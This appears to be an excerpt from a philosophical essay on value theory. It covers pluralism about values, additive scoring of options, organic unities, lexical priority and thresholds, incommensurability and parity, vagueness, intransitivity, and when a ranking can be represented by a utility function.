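If pleasure is the only basic value, knowledge is good only when it leads to pleasure. But people often choose knowledge or understanding over pleasure. At the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers so that he could think clearly. If thinking clearly gave him less pleasure than the drugs would have, a hedonist has to say that he chose wrongly. A monist who dislikes this conclusion can look for a different basic value, or try to show that clear thinking leads to more pleasure after all. A pluralist can avoid the conclusion by adding knowledge as another basic value.

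But adding more basic values to the list doesn't solve every problem. Suppose a torturer enjoys his victim's pain. A hedonist has to say that the torturer's enjoyment makes the situation better than if he had felt nothing. A pluralist who lists pleasure alongside knowledge and virtue has the same problem, unless she can explain how the pleasure and its context together determine the situation's value.

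Pluralists also appeal to regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that we can reasonably regret what we gave up even when we chose correctly. If there were only one value and we chose the option with more of it, we would seem to have nothing to regret. Hurka answers with a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. We ought to give the ten, but we can regret that the first person gets nothing. Mason objects that this isn't *moral* regret, because what matters morally to a hedonist is pleasure, not whose pleasure it is. Still, Hurka has explained how a monist could reasonably feel regret, so pluralists would have to show that the regret people feel is specifically moral.

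### Do several values bring gaps?

Suppose the better outcome is the one with more value, and one outcome contains more pleasure while another contains more knowledge. If pleasure is the only basic value, the first is better. If knowledge is also a basic value, it is unclear which is better. Some pluralists count this in their favour, because gaps in the ranking of outcomes would explain why some choices are so difficult. Some monists take it as a reason to reject pluralism. They argue that practical wisdom requires making correct choices even in complicated situations, which would be impossible if we could not compare the options.

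Schroeder thinks monists do better here, but only because monism is also compatible with gaps. Suppose Mill was a monist about happiness, and Ann has slightly more of the higher pleasures while Bea has many more of the lower ones. Because happiness consists of both kinds of pleasure, it may be indeterminate which of them is happier. If so, it is also indeterminate whose life is better, even though happiness is the only value.

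Pluralism doesn't explain gaps very well either. We may think that Rodin was neither a better nor a worse artist than Mozart, and that they were not equally good. If the reason were only that one was a better sculptor and the other a better composer, we could not compare Rodin with Salieri, who was also a better composer than Rodin. But Rodin was clearly a better artist than Salieri. (This example concerns how good someone is as an artist, which may not work in the same way as how good an outcome is.)

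We can also compare things that have no common unit of measurement. Chang calls such things incommensurable, which she distinguishes from incomparable. Williams thought it baseless to assume that two considerations need a common measure before we can weigh them. For example, people weigh a building's beauty against its cost without converting both into a third thing. Whatever explains gaps in a ranking, we can't tell whether there are any just by counting the basic values, because we also need to know how the values combine.

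### Adding up scores

The simplest method is to give each option a score for each value and add up the scores. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the mathematics of decisions with several criteria, write the total as

$$V(x) = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots + v_n(x_n)$$

where *x*₁ is the option's level on the first attribute, and *v*₁ turns that level into a score. Adding the amounts themselves would be too crude. Someone might prefer three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefer three of each to six pairs of trousers. Scores can represent this if the second three pairs of trousers add less than the first three.

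Bouyssou and Pirlot show how to find the scores with the example of a consultant choosing an office. He cares about his commute, the share of his clients who live nearby, the rent, and two other attributes. Suppose an increase in nearby clients from 70% to 78% would exactly make up for a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20. Starting from 78%, he would need an increase to 88% to make up for the same five minutes. The steps from 70% to 78% and from 78% to 88% must then add equally to the score, since each makes up for the same difference in commute. By repeating the question, an analyst can build a scale for clients, with that five-minute difference as the unit.

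A pluralist can use sums too. The consultant can count a short commute and nearby clients toward one total without thinking they are good in the same way, because the total represents how he ranks the offices and need not measure any more basic value.

The method requires that his trade-offs among any set of attributes not depend on the levels of the rest, a condition decision theorists call *mutual preferential independence*. If he would accept five more minutes for eight more percentage points when the rent is low, he must also make the same trade when the rent is high. According to *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, this is one of the most widely used conditions for constructing a utility function. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the classic textbook treatment.

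Any ranking that comes from a sum satisfies independence, because when two options have the same level on an attribute, its scores cancel out. The converse needs further conditions. Bouyssou and Pirlot state a theorem for cases where at least three attributes matter. The ranking must be complete, meaning that any two options can be compared, and transitive, meaning that if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The attributes must vary finely enough for a change in one to compensate exactly for a change in another. No level of an attribute may be so good that repeated equal steps never reach it. Under these conditions, independence guarantees that there are scores whose sums reproduce the ranking. Since the theorem assumes a complete ranking, it can't show that there are no gaps. The economist Gérard Debreu published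 a theorem on sums of this kind in 1960, and Wakker generalised it in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988).

With two attributes, independence is not enough. Suppose Alice always prefers higher pay to lower pay and a shorter commute to a longer one, other things equal. She also has these preferences between jobs, which match a ranking that Bouyssou and Pirlot give:

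| Alice prefers | to |
|---|---|
| High pay, long commute | Middle pay, medium commute |
| Middle pay, medium commute | Low pay, short commute |
| Middle pay, short commute | High pay, medium commute |
| Low pay, medium commute | Middle pay, long commute |

The first two rows imply that the scores for high pay and a long commute add up to more than those for low pay and a short commute. But adding the last two rows and cancelling what appears on both sides implies that they add up to less. So no scores fit, even though these preferences belong to a complete and transitive ranking of all nine possible jobs. For two attributes that vary finely, the theorem also needs the Thomsen condition, which requires her trade-offs to fit together as sums do.

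People often write the sum with weights, multiplying each attribute's score, from 0 to 1, by a weight. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a critical mistake to set the weights by asking which attribute is more important. A weight represents the difference in value between the worst and best levels on the attribute's scale. If the scale runs from the lowest rent to the highest, and these differ by only ten dollars, rent should have a tiny weight, however much the consultant cares about money. Weights that a machine learns from data also depend on the range of the scale.

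Hurka makes a similar point about goods. Suppose one unit of knowledge is worth two units of pleasure, so that knowledge seems the greater good. If we measure knowledge in units a quarter of the size, one unit of knowledge is worth only half a unit of pleasure. Hurka thinks we can still call one good greater in a looser sense, if most people should usually choose it when the two conflict.

### When the parts affect each other

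Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white with beef, and white wine to red with fish. No separate scores for food and wine can be added together to give both preferences. The beef score is the same whichever wine is chosen, so the first preference requires red to score higher than white. By the same reasoning, the second requires white to score higher than red. Weights don't help, because a weighted score is just another score. Multiplying positive scores doesn't help either, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

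Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes. The diner also cares about how well the wine suits the food, and if we add a score for that, the sum fits her ranking. Adding an attribute is often sensible, but if we may add any attribute we like, we could give every whole meal its own score. A sum would then fit any ranking the diner had given us, and we couldn't use it to predict how she would rank other meals.

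Moore thought that many of the most valuable things resemble the meal. According to his *principle of organic unities*, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. One of his examples is the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought was very valuable even though the object and consciousness each have little value, if any, on their own. Zimmerman and Bradley also describe an example from W. D. Ross, in which it is better for a good person to be happy and a bad person unhappy than the reverse. Both situations contain one good person, one bad person, one happy person and one unhappy person, so a simple sum would make the two situations equally good.

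Hurka interprets Mill's higher pleasures as another example. Reading poetry without pleasure has no value, and pleasure by itself has little, but enjoying poetry is very good. A product captures this better than a sum, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Logarithms can't turn this product into a sum, since zero has no logarithm.

Chang's example is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a formula for combining values. She argues that a life that gains pleasure and loses nothing else may be no better overall, because it is now unbalanced. If she is right, we can't even assume that an option is better when it has more of one value and no less of any other.

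Jonathan Dancy agrees with Moore that context matters but disagrees about how. Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, so a torturer's pleasure must be as good as the same pleasure anywhere else, even though the whole that consists of pleasure at suffering is bad. Dancy thinks that the value of the part can itself change with context, even from good to bad.

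| Account | Pleasure | Pain | Whole as a whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 3 | −10 | 0 | −7 |
| Moore | 3 | −10 | −5 | −12 |
| Dancy | −2 | −10 | 0 | −12 |

If values are simply added, the torturer's enjoyment improves the situation from −10 to −7. On the other two accounts, it makes the situation worse. Hurka argues that Moore's approach and Dancy's can always produce the same totals, so choosing between them doesn't affect how situations rank.

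The choice between Moore's view and Dancy's does affect what we say about the parts. In *Atomism/Holism about Value*, a supplement to his article, Schroeder asks why Dancy should say that the pleasure is bad because of the pain, rather than that the pain is worse because someone enjoys it. The total would also be −12 if the pleasure's value stayed at 3 and the pain's fell to −15. Moore doesn't have to choose, since he attributes the extra badness to the two together. He can also still judge how good something is by imagining it alone.

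Campbell Brown sides with Moore in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007). If the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts, and a part has the same value everywhere, then context can never make a difference, which Brown considers absurd. To avoid this, Moore gives up the first assumption and Dancy gives up the second. Brown thinks Dancy's choice multiplies values needlessly, because the same pleasure could have a different value in every situation. But Hurka thinks variable values sometimes fit better. When someone reaches a goal after years of work, we usually say that her success made her work more valuable, not that it gave value to some larger whole.

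Some philosophers have tried to defend the claim that values add up by restricting which values are counted. Zimmerman and Bradley describe a whole made of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, so its value should be 60. But each pair of these goods is also a part of the whole, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50, so counting them as well would give 180. We can avoid this by counting only things with *basic* intrinsic value. Fred Feldman proposes that the value of a world is the sum of the basic values in it, and that no organic unity can cancel a basic value. He then needs another way to account for the torturer. He could count enjoying someone's suffering as a single basic item with a negative value. This resembles adding a score for how well the wine suits the food, and if we did it in every difficult case, the claim that values add up would mean very little.

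### Priorities and thresholds

Some philosophers think that certain values should not be traded off against others. One value has *lexical priority* over another if any difference in the first outweighs every difference in the second. Dictionaries order words this way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

Ross gave virtue lexical priority over pleasure in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), although he described the two as impossible to measure on the same scale. He argued that otherwise a long enough pleasure, or one that enough people enjoyed, would outweigh a little virtue, which he found incredible. Zimmerman and Bradley point out that if any amount of virtue is better than any amount of pleasure, we can rank the two after all. Lexical priority therefore creates no gaps in the ranking, though in general we can't represent it by giving each option a single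 real number.

The main objection to lexical priority is that it lets a tiny gain in the higher value outweigh any loss in the lower one. If virtue has priority over pleasure, a virtuous person in constant agony has an overwhelmingly good life, and her life would be worse if she were slightly less virtuous but in ecstasy. Hurka finds this hard to accept, and I think most readers will agree with him.

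If virtue also comes in fine degrees, two lives will almost never be exactly equal in virtue, so pleasure would almost never affect which life is better.

Hurka prefers to limit the value of a virtuous attitude relative to the value of its object. Compassion for someone's pain is good, but it can't be as good as the pain is bad. Otherwise, pain with compassion could be better than neither. Virtue can still outweigh pleasure on this view. If a good attitude is worth up to half as much as its object, then pursuing ten units of pleasure for someone else can be worth five, which is more than one unit of pleasure for oneself.

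Another response is to replace the priority with a threshold. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) call one good *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and *weakly superior* if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. James Griffin's view is of the weaker kind. He thinks we would rank enough years of an excellent life above any number of years of a very poor one. Weak superiority avoids the objection about tiny gains, because a small amount of the higher good may still be worth less than a large amount of the lower one.

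Mason describes how a monist could explain such thresholds. We enjoy each further doughnut less than the last. If the first is worth 1 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, no number of doughnuts is worth 2. Anything worth more than 2 is then better than any number of doughnuts, even though everything is on one scale. This works only if the value of each further doughnut shrinks fast enough. If they were worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit. Griffin denies that thresholds depend on diminishing value. He thinks he could rank a certain amount of one thing above any amount of another even if more of the second never became less valuable to him.

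Thresholds have a surprising consequence when pleasures form a series from the best to the most trivial, each only slightly worse than the one before. If some amount of the best pleasure is better than any amount of the most trivial, then somewhere in the series, some amount of one pleasure must be better than any amount of the next. Otherwise, enough of the second pleasure could match any amount of the first, enough of the third could match that, and so on, until enough of the most trivial pleasure matched any amount of the best.

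Rabinowicz and Arrhenius conclude in *Millian Superiorities* that such breaks are unavoidable but less drastic than others had suggested. Even if the first pleasure is strongly superior to the last, no pleasure in the series has to be strongly superior to the next. A defender of thresholds could also try to avoid the break by accepting gaps in the ranking. The argument for the break assumes that if one amount is not better than another, the second is at least as good, which is false if there is a gap between them.

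### Two exchange rates for a life

Some readers take Kant's claim that persons are above price to mean that respect for them has lexical priority over everything else. This would forbid trading a life for money, but it would not by itself settle how to trade lives for other lives. Schroeder describes a weaker view on which killing one person to save one other is unacceptable, but killing one to save some larger number *n* would be acceptable.

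Suppose *n* is 100. Someone considering whether to kill must then treat the victim's life as equal to 100 lives saved. But someone only deciding whom to rescue could treat all lives equally, and save two people instead of one. Schroeder compares the difference to buying and selling, since a life has a higher value when we are going to take it than when we are going to save it. He says this would be an intelligible kind of incommensurability, because a human life would have no single value. But it doesn't require any gaps, since we can still use the two rates together to decide what to do.

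We could write this view as a sum by weighting each life taken 100 times as heavily as each life saved. The weights would then depend on what the agent does, not only on who lives and who dies. Hurka describes a different explanation for the greater weight on killing, in which a life has the same value in both cases but the duty not to destroy it is stronger than the duty to preserve it.

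## Can any two options be ranked?

The theorem about sums assumed a complete ranking, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Many philosophers doubt that values provide such a ranking. Their examples are usually choices between very different kinds of good things, such as a career in law and a career in music. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. Philosophers disagree about whether these cases really are gaps in the ranking and, if so, what explains them.

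### No common unit, or no ranking

"Incommensurable" began as a mathematical term. The followers of Pythagoras discovered that no unit of length, however small, goes exactly into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) recounts a legend that the gods drowned Hippasus of Metapontum for revealing this. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so two lengths can be ranked even when they have no common unit.

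In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang gives an example of options that are incommensurable but still comparable. No single unit measures the worth of both a new car and a donation to Oxfam, but the donation may still be morally better. Incomparable options, however, are always incommensurable, because a shared unit would be a way of comparing them.

Other writers use the words differently. The philosopher Joseph Raz treats them as synonyms. The 2021 version of the Stanford article uses "incommensurable" to mean that there is no common unit, but the 2025 revision, Andersson and Hsieh's *Incommensurable Values*, applies the word to gaps.

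### Better in what respect?

A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Chang argues that "better" works the same way. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, but it makes no sense to ask which fruit is better without specifying the respect in which we are comparing them. She calls this respect the *covering consideration*.

A claim that two things are incomparable also needs a covering consideration, the respect in which they are being compared. In an example from Andersson and Hsieh, an act that promotes equality and an act that promotes liberty may seem impossible to rank overall, although the second is clearly better at increasing liberty. Almost any two things can be ranked in some respect, so the question is whether we can rank them in the respect that matters to the choice.

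Some comparisons fail because the quality being compared doesn't apply to the things in question. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour blue, because neither can have a taste. Chang calls such pairs *noncomparable* and thinks they matter little, since nobody has to choose between a number and a colour by taste.

She also separates comparisons of values from comparisons of options. We may be unable to rank happiness and the pleasure of eating, in the abstract, by how much they contribute to a good life. But the happiness of achieving a worthwhile lifelong goal may still contribute more than the pleasure of a lukewarm cup of coffee. So even if two values can't be ranked, some of the options that involve them may be. Most of the recent debate is about options.

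### The small-improvement argument

Suppose Alice could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better for her. If the two were equally good, even a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Now suppose the law firm raises its offer from $80,000 a year to $81,000. The legal career is now slightly better, but it still doesn't seem better than the musical career.

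The example of the two careers comes from Raz, and Chang named the reasoning the *small-improvement argument*:

1. Law at 80,000 is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law at 81,000 is better than law at 80,000.
3. Law at 81,000 is not better than music.
4. Therefore law at 80,000 and music are not equally good either, and there is a gap between them.

The conclusion follows because, if law at 80,000 and music were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. Law at 81,000 is better than law at 80,000, so it would also be better than music, which contradicts the third premise.

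The argument is older than the debate about gaps in value. According to Andersson and Hsieh, R. Duncan Luce published a version of it about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Raz later turned it into a test. Andersson and Herlitz report in *Value Incommensurability* that he thought we could recognise a gap by finding an improvement to one option that doesn't make it better than the other.

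The second premise is the safest. More money might conceivably make a career worse, but the argument needs only one small change that improves the career, and a shorter commute would also work. The inference is also hard to reject. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, regards it as a principle of logic that anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other.

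The first and third premises are less secure, because both are claims that something is *not* better. When Alice compares the two careers, she finds only that she cannot identify a better one. Perhaps neither is better, but one might be better without her knowing it, or the question might have no definite answer. Chang herself accepts that the small-improvement argument doesn't rule out vagueness.

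Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is only that law is not better than music, worse than it, or equally good. It would take a further argument to show that the two careers cannot be compared at all. There are four main explanations of what is happening:

| Explanation | Is law better than music? | Can we compare them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | There is an answer, but we don't know it | Yes |
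| Incomparability | No, and it is not worse or equally good | No |
| Parity | No, and it is not worse or equally good | Yes, they are on a par |
| Vagueness | There is no definite answer | Yes, but it is indefinite how they compare |

### Ignorance

If two large jars of coins look about equally full and someone adds a coin to one, we still cannot tell by looking which jar holds more, although there is a fact about it. Alice's careers could be similar. If music is worth 65 to her and law 60, the raise adds 1, and she can judge these amounts only to within 10, then music is better both before and after the raise, but she cannot tell. The first premise would be false, and she would find the choice just as hard.

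Some philosophers go further and argue that there could not be any gaps. Donald Regan held that we can rank the options in every conflict of values by a single common value. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue against gaps from the way comparatives work in language. On one version of their argument, logic guarantees that of any two things, one is at least as good as the other. If so, anyone who thinks they have found a gap is mistaken.

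The main objection to the ignorance view is that more information often doesn't seem to help. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that we could find out whether music is a higher art than sculpture by studying the two arts or asking experts. This doesn't refute the ignorance view, since there could be facts that nobody can discover, but it makes the view harder to believe. Someone who knew every detail of how both of Alice's careers would go might still be unable to rank them. On the ignorance view, the missing fact would then have to be about goodness itself.

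### Incomparability

Raz thought the careers seem neither better, worse nor equally good because they are none of these. He accepted the premises as they stand, without adding hidden facts or a new relation.

Raz also thought that some relationships depend on incomparability. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz rejected the inference that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, because it would mean that anyone who took the money was acting against reason. In his view, people who think companionship and money can be compared are not capable of companionship, though they may live well in other ways.

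Chang objects that this would make incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument is also about what spouses have to believe, so it would need a further step to show that the belief is true.

Isaiah Berlin and others have thought that gaps in the ranking arise because there are several basic values. Schroeder's comparison of Rodin with Salieri showed that this explanation predicts more gaps than there are. The argument from practical wisdom concerns what to do, not how good someone is as an artist, so even if it ruled out gaps between outcomes, it would leave the gap between Rodin and Mozart.

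Elizabeth Anderson gives a different reason for doubting that we can always compare things. She thinks that a comparison with no practical purpose is neither true nor false, and that ranking every work of art would be foolish and boring. Chang agrees that many such comparisons are pointless, but a museum curator with room for only one of two paintings may need to compare them.

### Parity

Chang thinks philosophers overlook a way of comparing options when they assume that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only possibilities. Someone who had never heard of things being equally good might make the same kind of mistake, and say that two identical bowls of ice cream cannot be compared because neither tastes better. Chang proposes a fourth relation, *parity*, and says that options related in this way are *on a par*.

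In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She uses the small-improvement argument to conclude that neither was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative. She then uses a chaining argument to show that they are still comparable.

Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, whom Benbaji calls Talentlessi in *A Context-Sensitive Semantics of Gradability*, so the two are comparable. A series of imagined sculptors could run from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the one before. Chang claims that if two very different things are comparable, a small change of a single kind in one of them cannot make them incomparable. Mozart is therefore comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other,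 and they are not equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them.

Chang's argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing enough grains one at a time leaves only a single grain. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument depends on vagueness in the same way, because "comparable" may have borderline cases. Chang replies that the word is not vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails. Someone who agrees with Raz also has a simple reason to reject Chang's principle, because Raz thinks comparability ends somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo.

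Derek Parfit and James Griffin had earlier proposed that some things are only *roughly equal*. In Parfit's example, a novelist and two poets compete for a literary prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but neither poet is better or worse than the novelist. Parfit thought this imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts and used perfectly precise concepts. Andersson and Hsieh find his idea too elusive to say exactly how it differs from parity.

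Wlodek Rabinowicz has given parity a clearer definition. He explains value in terms of which preferences are rational. One option is better than another if reason *requires* us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason *permits* us to prefer either one.

In Alice's case, suppose that exactly two rankings are permissible:

- law at 81,000, then law at 80,000, then music
- music, then law at 81,000, then law at 80,000

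The better-paid legal job comes above the worse-paid one in both rankings, so it is better. Music comes first in one ranking and last in the other, so it is on a par with both legal jobs. All the premises of the small-improvement argument are then true, and we don't have to suppose that Alice is ignorant of anything.

The same method allows many more relations than Chang's four. Given two options, Alice could prefer one, prefer the other, be indifferent, or have no attitude that compares them. Each of these four attitudes may or may not be permissible, but at least one must be permissible, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. Rabinowicz acknowledges that some of these may be only logical possibilities.

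His model shows that parity is coherent, but accepting the model requires explaining value in terms of rational preference. Johan Gustafsson also doubts that it keeps the usual relations between preferences intact. He argues that if Chang's argument for a fourth value relation works, a parallel argument shows that there is a fourth kind of preference.

### Vagueness

John Broome agrees that there is often no definite answer about which option is better, but thinks this is ordinary vagueness, like that of the word "bald". Some people are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter.

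To examine the gap, Broome keeps one option fixed and varies the other continuously. Suppose we compare music with legal jobs at every salary from 20,000 to a million. The best-paid jobs are better than music and the worst-paid are worse. If only one salary lies between these two groups, Broome takes that job to be as good as music. If a range of salaries lies between them, no job in that range can be exactly as good as music, because every better-paid job in the range would then be better than music.

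Broome distinguishes two possibilities for the jobs in this range. If the indeterminacy is *hard*, it is false that the job is better than music and false that music is better than the job. If it is *soft*, neither claim is true or false. Raz's and Chang's views both require hard indeterminacy, but Broome thinks it is soft.

His 1997 argument depends on a *collapsing principle*. Broome argues that if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, but not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* must be better, since it has an advantage that *y* lacks. New suburbs of Canberra are named after great Australians, and he imagines that the next must be named after the greatest one without a suburb. If it were false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, he thinks it would be quite wrong to give the suburb to Wye.

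Suppose there were hard indeterminacy for salaries between about 60,000 and 120,000, with a blurred upper boundary. At 120,000, say, it would be neither true nor false that the legal job was better than music, but it would be false that music was better. By the collapsing principle, the legal job would then have to be better, so 120,000 could not be a borderline case. The same reasoning applies to any salary near the boundary, so hard indeterminacy would require a sharp boundary, where a tiny raise turned "law is better" from false to true. Broome finds that implausible. He admits that his own view also has a sharp boundary, between salaries where "law is better" is true and those where it is not true, but he thinks this is less implausible.

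The collapsing principle has not held up well. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls it dubious. Chang thinks it is plausible only where there is a common unit, as with weight.

Luke Elson devised a counterexample to the collapsing principle in which he prefers a holiday in any large country to one in any country that isn't large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is a better destination for him than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is better, which is possible only if France is large. By the same reasoning, it implies that China is better than France, which is possible only if France is *not* large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

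In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a 2022 chapter, Broome accepts this counterexample. He points out that it is contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. Carlson and others have noticed that a weaker version, on which *x* must be either better than *y* or equally good, avoids the contradiction and would still rule out hard indeterminacy. Broome sees no independent reason to believe the weaker version.

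Broome now relies more on the way the case for law seems to grow stronger as the salary rises. Vagueness can explain this, because there are many acceptable ways to make "better" precise, and law is better than music on more of them when the job pays 110,000 than when it pays 70,000. If the indeterminacy were hard, "better than music" would be equally false of both jobs. Broome concedes that something else might explain the difference.

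Other defenders of the vagueness view don't rely on the collapsing principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of gaps. Since everyone already believes in vagueness, we then wouldn't need to add incomparability or parity to our theory. That is a good reason to try vagueness first, but it doesn't show that every gap is a case of vagueness. Raz, for example, believed in both vagueness and incomparability.

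Chang's main reply is that we can settle a borderline case by stipulation. If we need to know whether Herbert is bald, we can choose a number of hairs, and no question remains. But if Alice stipulated that law counts as better than music, the question of how the two careers compare would still seem open. Someone who thinks gaps are vague has to explain why that question seems open, perhaps by pointing out that far more depends on Alice's career than on whether we call Herbert bald.

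### Choosing across a gap

Some philosophers think a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as the alternatives. On that view, Alice could not justify choosing either career if there were a gap between them. Amartya Sen requires only that no alternative be better, which would allow her to choose either. Chang thinks the options must be comparable, so Alice could justify choosing either if they are on a par, but not if they are incomparable. If they are on a par, she can also commit herself to one and so give herself a new reason to stick with it.

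A series of such choices can leave someone with a worse option than one they turned down, even if no single choice seemed wrong. Suppose that on Monday Alice turns down a law job paying 81,000 to become a musician. On Tuesday she changes her mind, but the firm now offers only 80,000, and she accepts.

Broome argues that vagueness explains this best. Under any precise meaning of "better", either law at 81,000 is better than music, or music is better than law at 80,000. This is because if law at 81,000 is not better than music, then music is at least as good as law at 81,000, and therefore better than law at 80,000. So Alice has definitely made a wrong choice, though there may be no answer to which one it was. If the gap were hard, neither choice would be wrong.

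This supports the vagueness view only if Alice made a mistake. Broome himself used to think someone in her position might have done nothing wrong, and a person who reconsiders and disowns an earlier decision doesn't seem irrational.

Rabinowicz can also say that Alice went wrong. Each of her choices matches a permissible preference, but she could not permissibly have both preferences at once, because she also prefers 81,000 to 80,000 and the three preferences would form a circle. Broome replies that we need to know why circular preferences are impermissible. If the reason is that they lead to results like Alice's, as in the money-pump argument, we have explained her mistake only by pointing to its result.

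Gaps also create a puzzle about risk, which Caspar Hare raised in 2010. Suppose a coin toss will decide Alice's career, and she can choose between two bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| With bonus | Law, plus a small bonus | Music, plus a small bonus |
| Without bonus | Music | Law |

Both bets give her an even chance of each career, but one also guarantees a bonus, so it seems obvious that she should take that one. Yet if the coin lands heads, she gets law with the bonus, which is not better than music, and if it lands tails, she gets music with the bonus, which is not better than law. It is hard to say why she should choose that bet when neither result is better. Hare thinks she should anyway. Andersson and Hsieh report little consensus on whether he is right.

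### Could "better than" go round in a circle?

A ranking can also fail when there seem to be no gaps. For example, a series of possible pains could start with a year of agony. Each of the others is slightly milder than the one before it but lasts twice as long. After 30 steps, we reach a mild headache that lasts 2³⁰ years, or about a billion.

At every step, the longer pain seems worse, because it is almost as intense and lasts twice as long. If "worse than" is transitive, the billion-year headache must be worse than the year of agony. Many people find this conclusion very hard to believe. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels use *spectrum arguments* like this one to argue that "better than" is not transitive. On their view, each pain in the series can be worse than the one before it while the agony is worse than the headache, so the comparisons form a circle.

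Much would follow if they were right. For instance, *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* (Yeoh, 2025) uses Temkin's work to criticise reasoning that places all possible futures on a single transitive scale of welfare.

Broome's view rules out such a circle. He regards transitivity as a principle of logic for every comparative. If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal, and anyone who denied this would not understand "taller". "Better" is the comparative of "good", so it should be transitive too. This is compatible with gaps, because transitivity applies only when one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third.

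Temkin could answer that goodness is unlike height because different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration might matter a lot when we compare two similar pains, but hardly at all when we compare agony with a headache. But if Ann is taller than Bea, Bea is older than Cal, and Cal is richer than Ann, no single relation forms a cycle. Similarly, if each comparison of pains has a different covering consideration, the series doesn't show that any one relation fails to be transitive.

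Temkin's defenders can insist that every comparison is about which pain is worse all things considered, and that what counts towards this varies from pair to pair. If someone replies that this relation should not be called "worse", the dispute becomes partly verbal. We might still have most reason to avoid the second pain rather than the first, the third rather than the second, and so on, but to avoid the first pain, the agony, rather than the last, the headache. We could not then work out what to do by arguing about the meaning of "worse".

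If "worse" must be transitive, at least one of our judgements about the pains is mistaken, but we still have to decide which. We could accept that the headache is worse than the agony, or we could say that one of the steps is false. The earlier series of pleasures had a step like this, where no amount of one pleasure could match a certain amount of the pleasure just before it. Someone who thinks that "worse" is vague can add that it is indefinite which step is false. This would help to explain why every step looks plausible, just as removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

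Philosophers who believe in gaps have another response, which they developed mainly for a similar argument about populations. Parfit's Continuum Argument begins with a large population with excellent lives. At each step the lives become slightly worse but there are many more of them, so the new population seems better. By transitivity, some enormous population whose members have lives barely worth living is better than the first one. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

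If two neighbouring populations are on a par, the larger is not better than the smaller, so the argument fails at that step. We can then keep transitivity, but we give up the assumption that any two populations can be ranked. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang argues that this is the only structural solution that keeps the idea that a large gain in quantity can make up for a small loss of quality. The claim that the larger population is not better is also easier to believe than the claim that it is worse.

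But the argument could get past that step if adding more people eventually made the larger population better. To block it, the two populations would have to remain on a par no matter how many people we added. Chang admits that parity doesn't usually work this way. For example, two careers may be on a par, but a large enough raise can make one of them better. She thinks the populations in Parfit's series may be an exception.

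## When can a ranking be written as a number, and must it have no gaps?

A machine that acts on Alice's values needs them in a form it can calculate with, usually a utility function, which gives each option a number. A *representation theorem* states the conditions a ranking must meet for such numbers to exist, and how much the numbers can change and still represent the ranking. The mathematics is the same whether we rank options by what Alice prefers or by what is better.

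We can write X ≿ Y for "X ranks at least as high as Y". If X ≿ Y is true and Y ≿ X is false, then X ranks strictly higher, which we write X ≻ Y. If both are true, X and Y rank equally, and if neither is true, there is a gap between them. A utility function *u* represents the ranking if

$$u(X) \ge u(Y) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad X \succsim Y$$

Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so only a complete ranking can have such a function. The ranking must also be transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive. These two conditions are enough if the number of options is finite. We can then score each option by counting how many options it ranks at least as high as, including itself. For Ben, this gives tuna 3, bread 2 and anchovies 1, as before.

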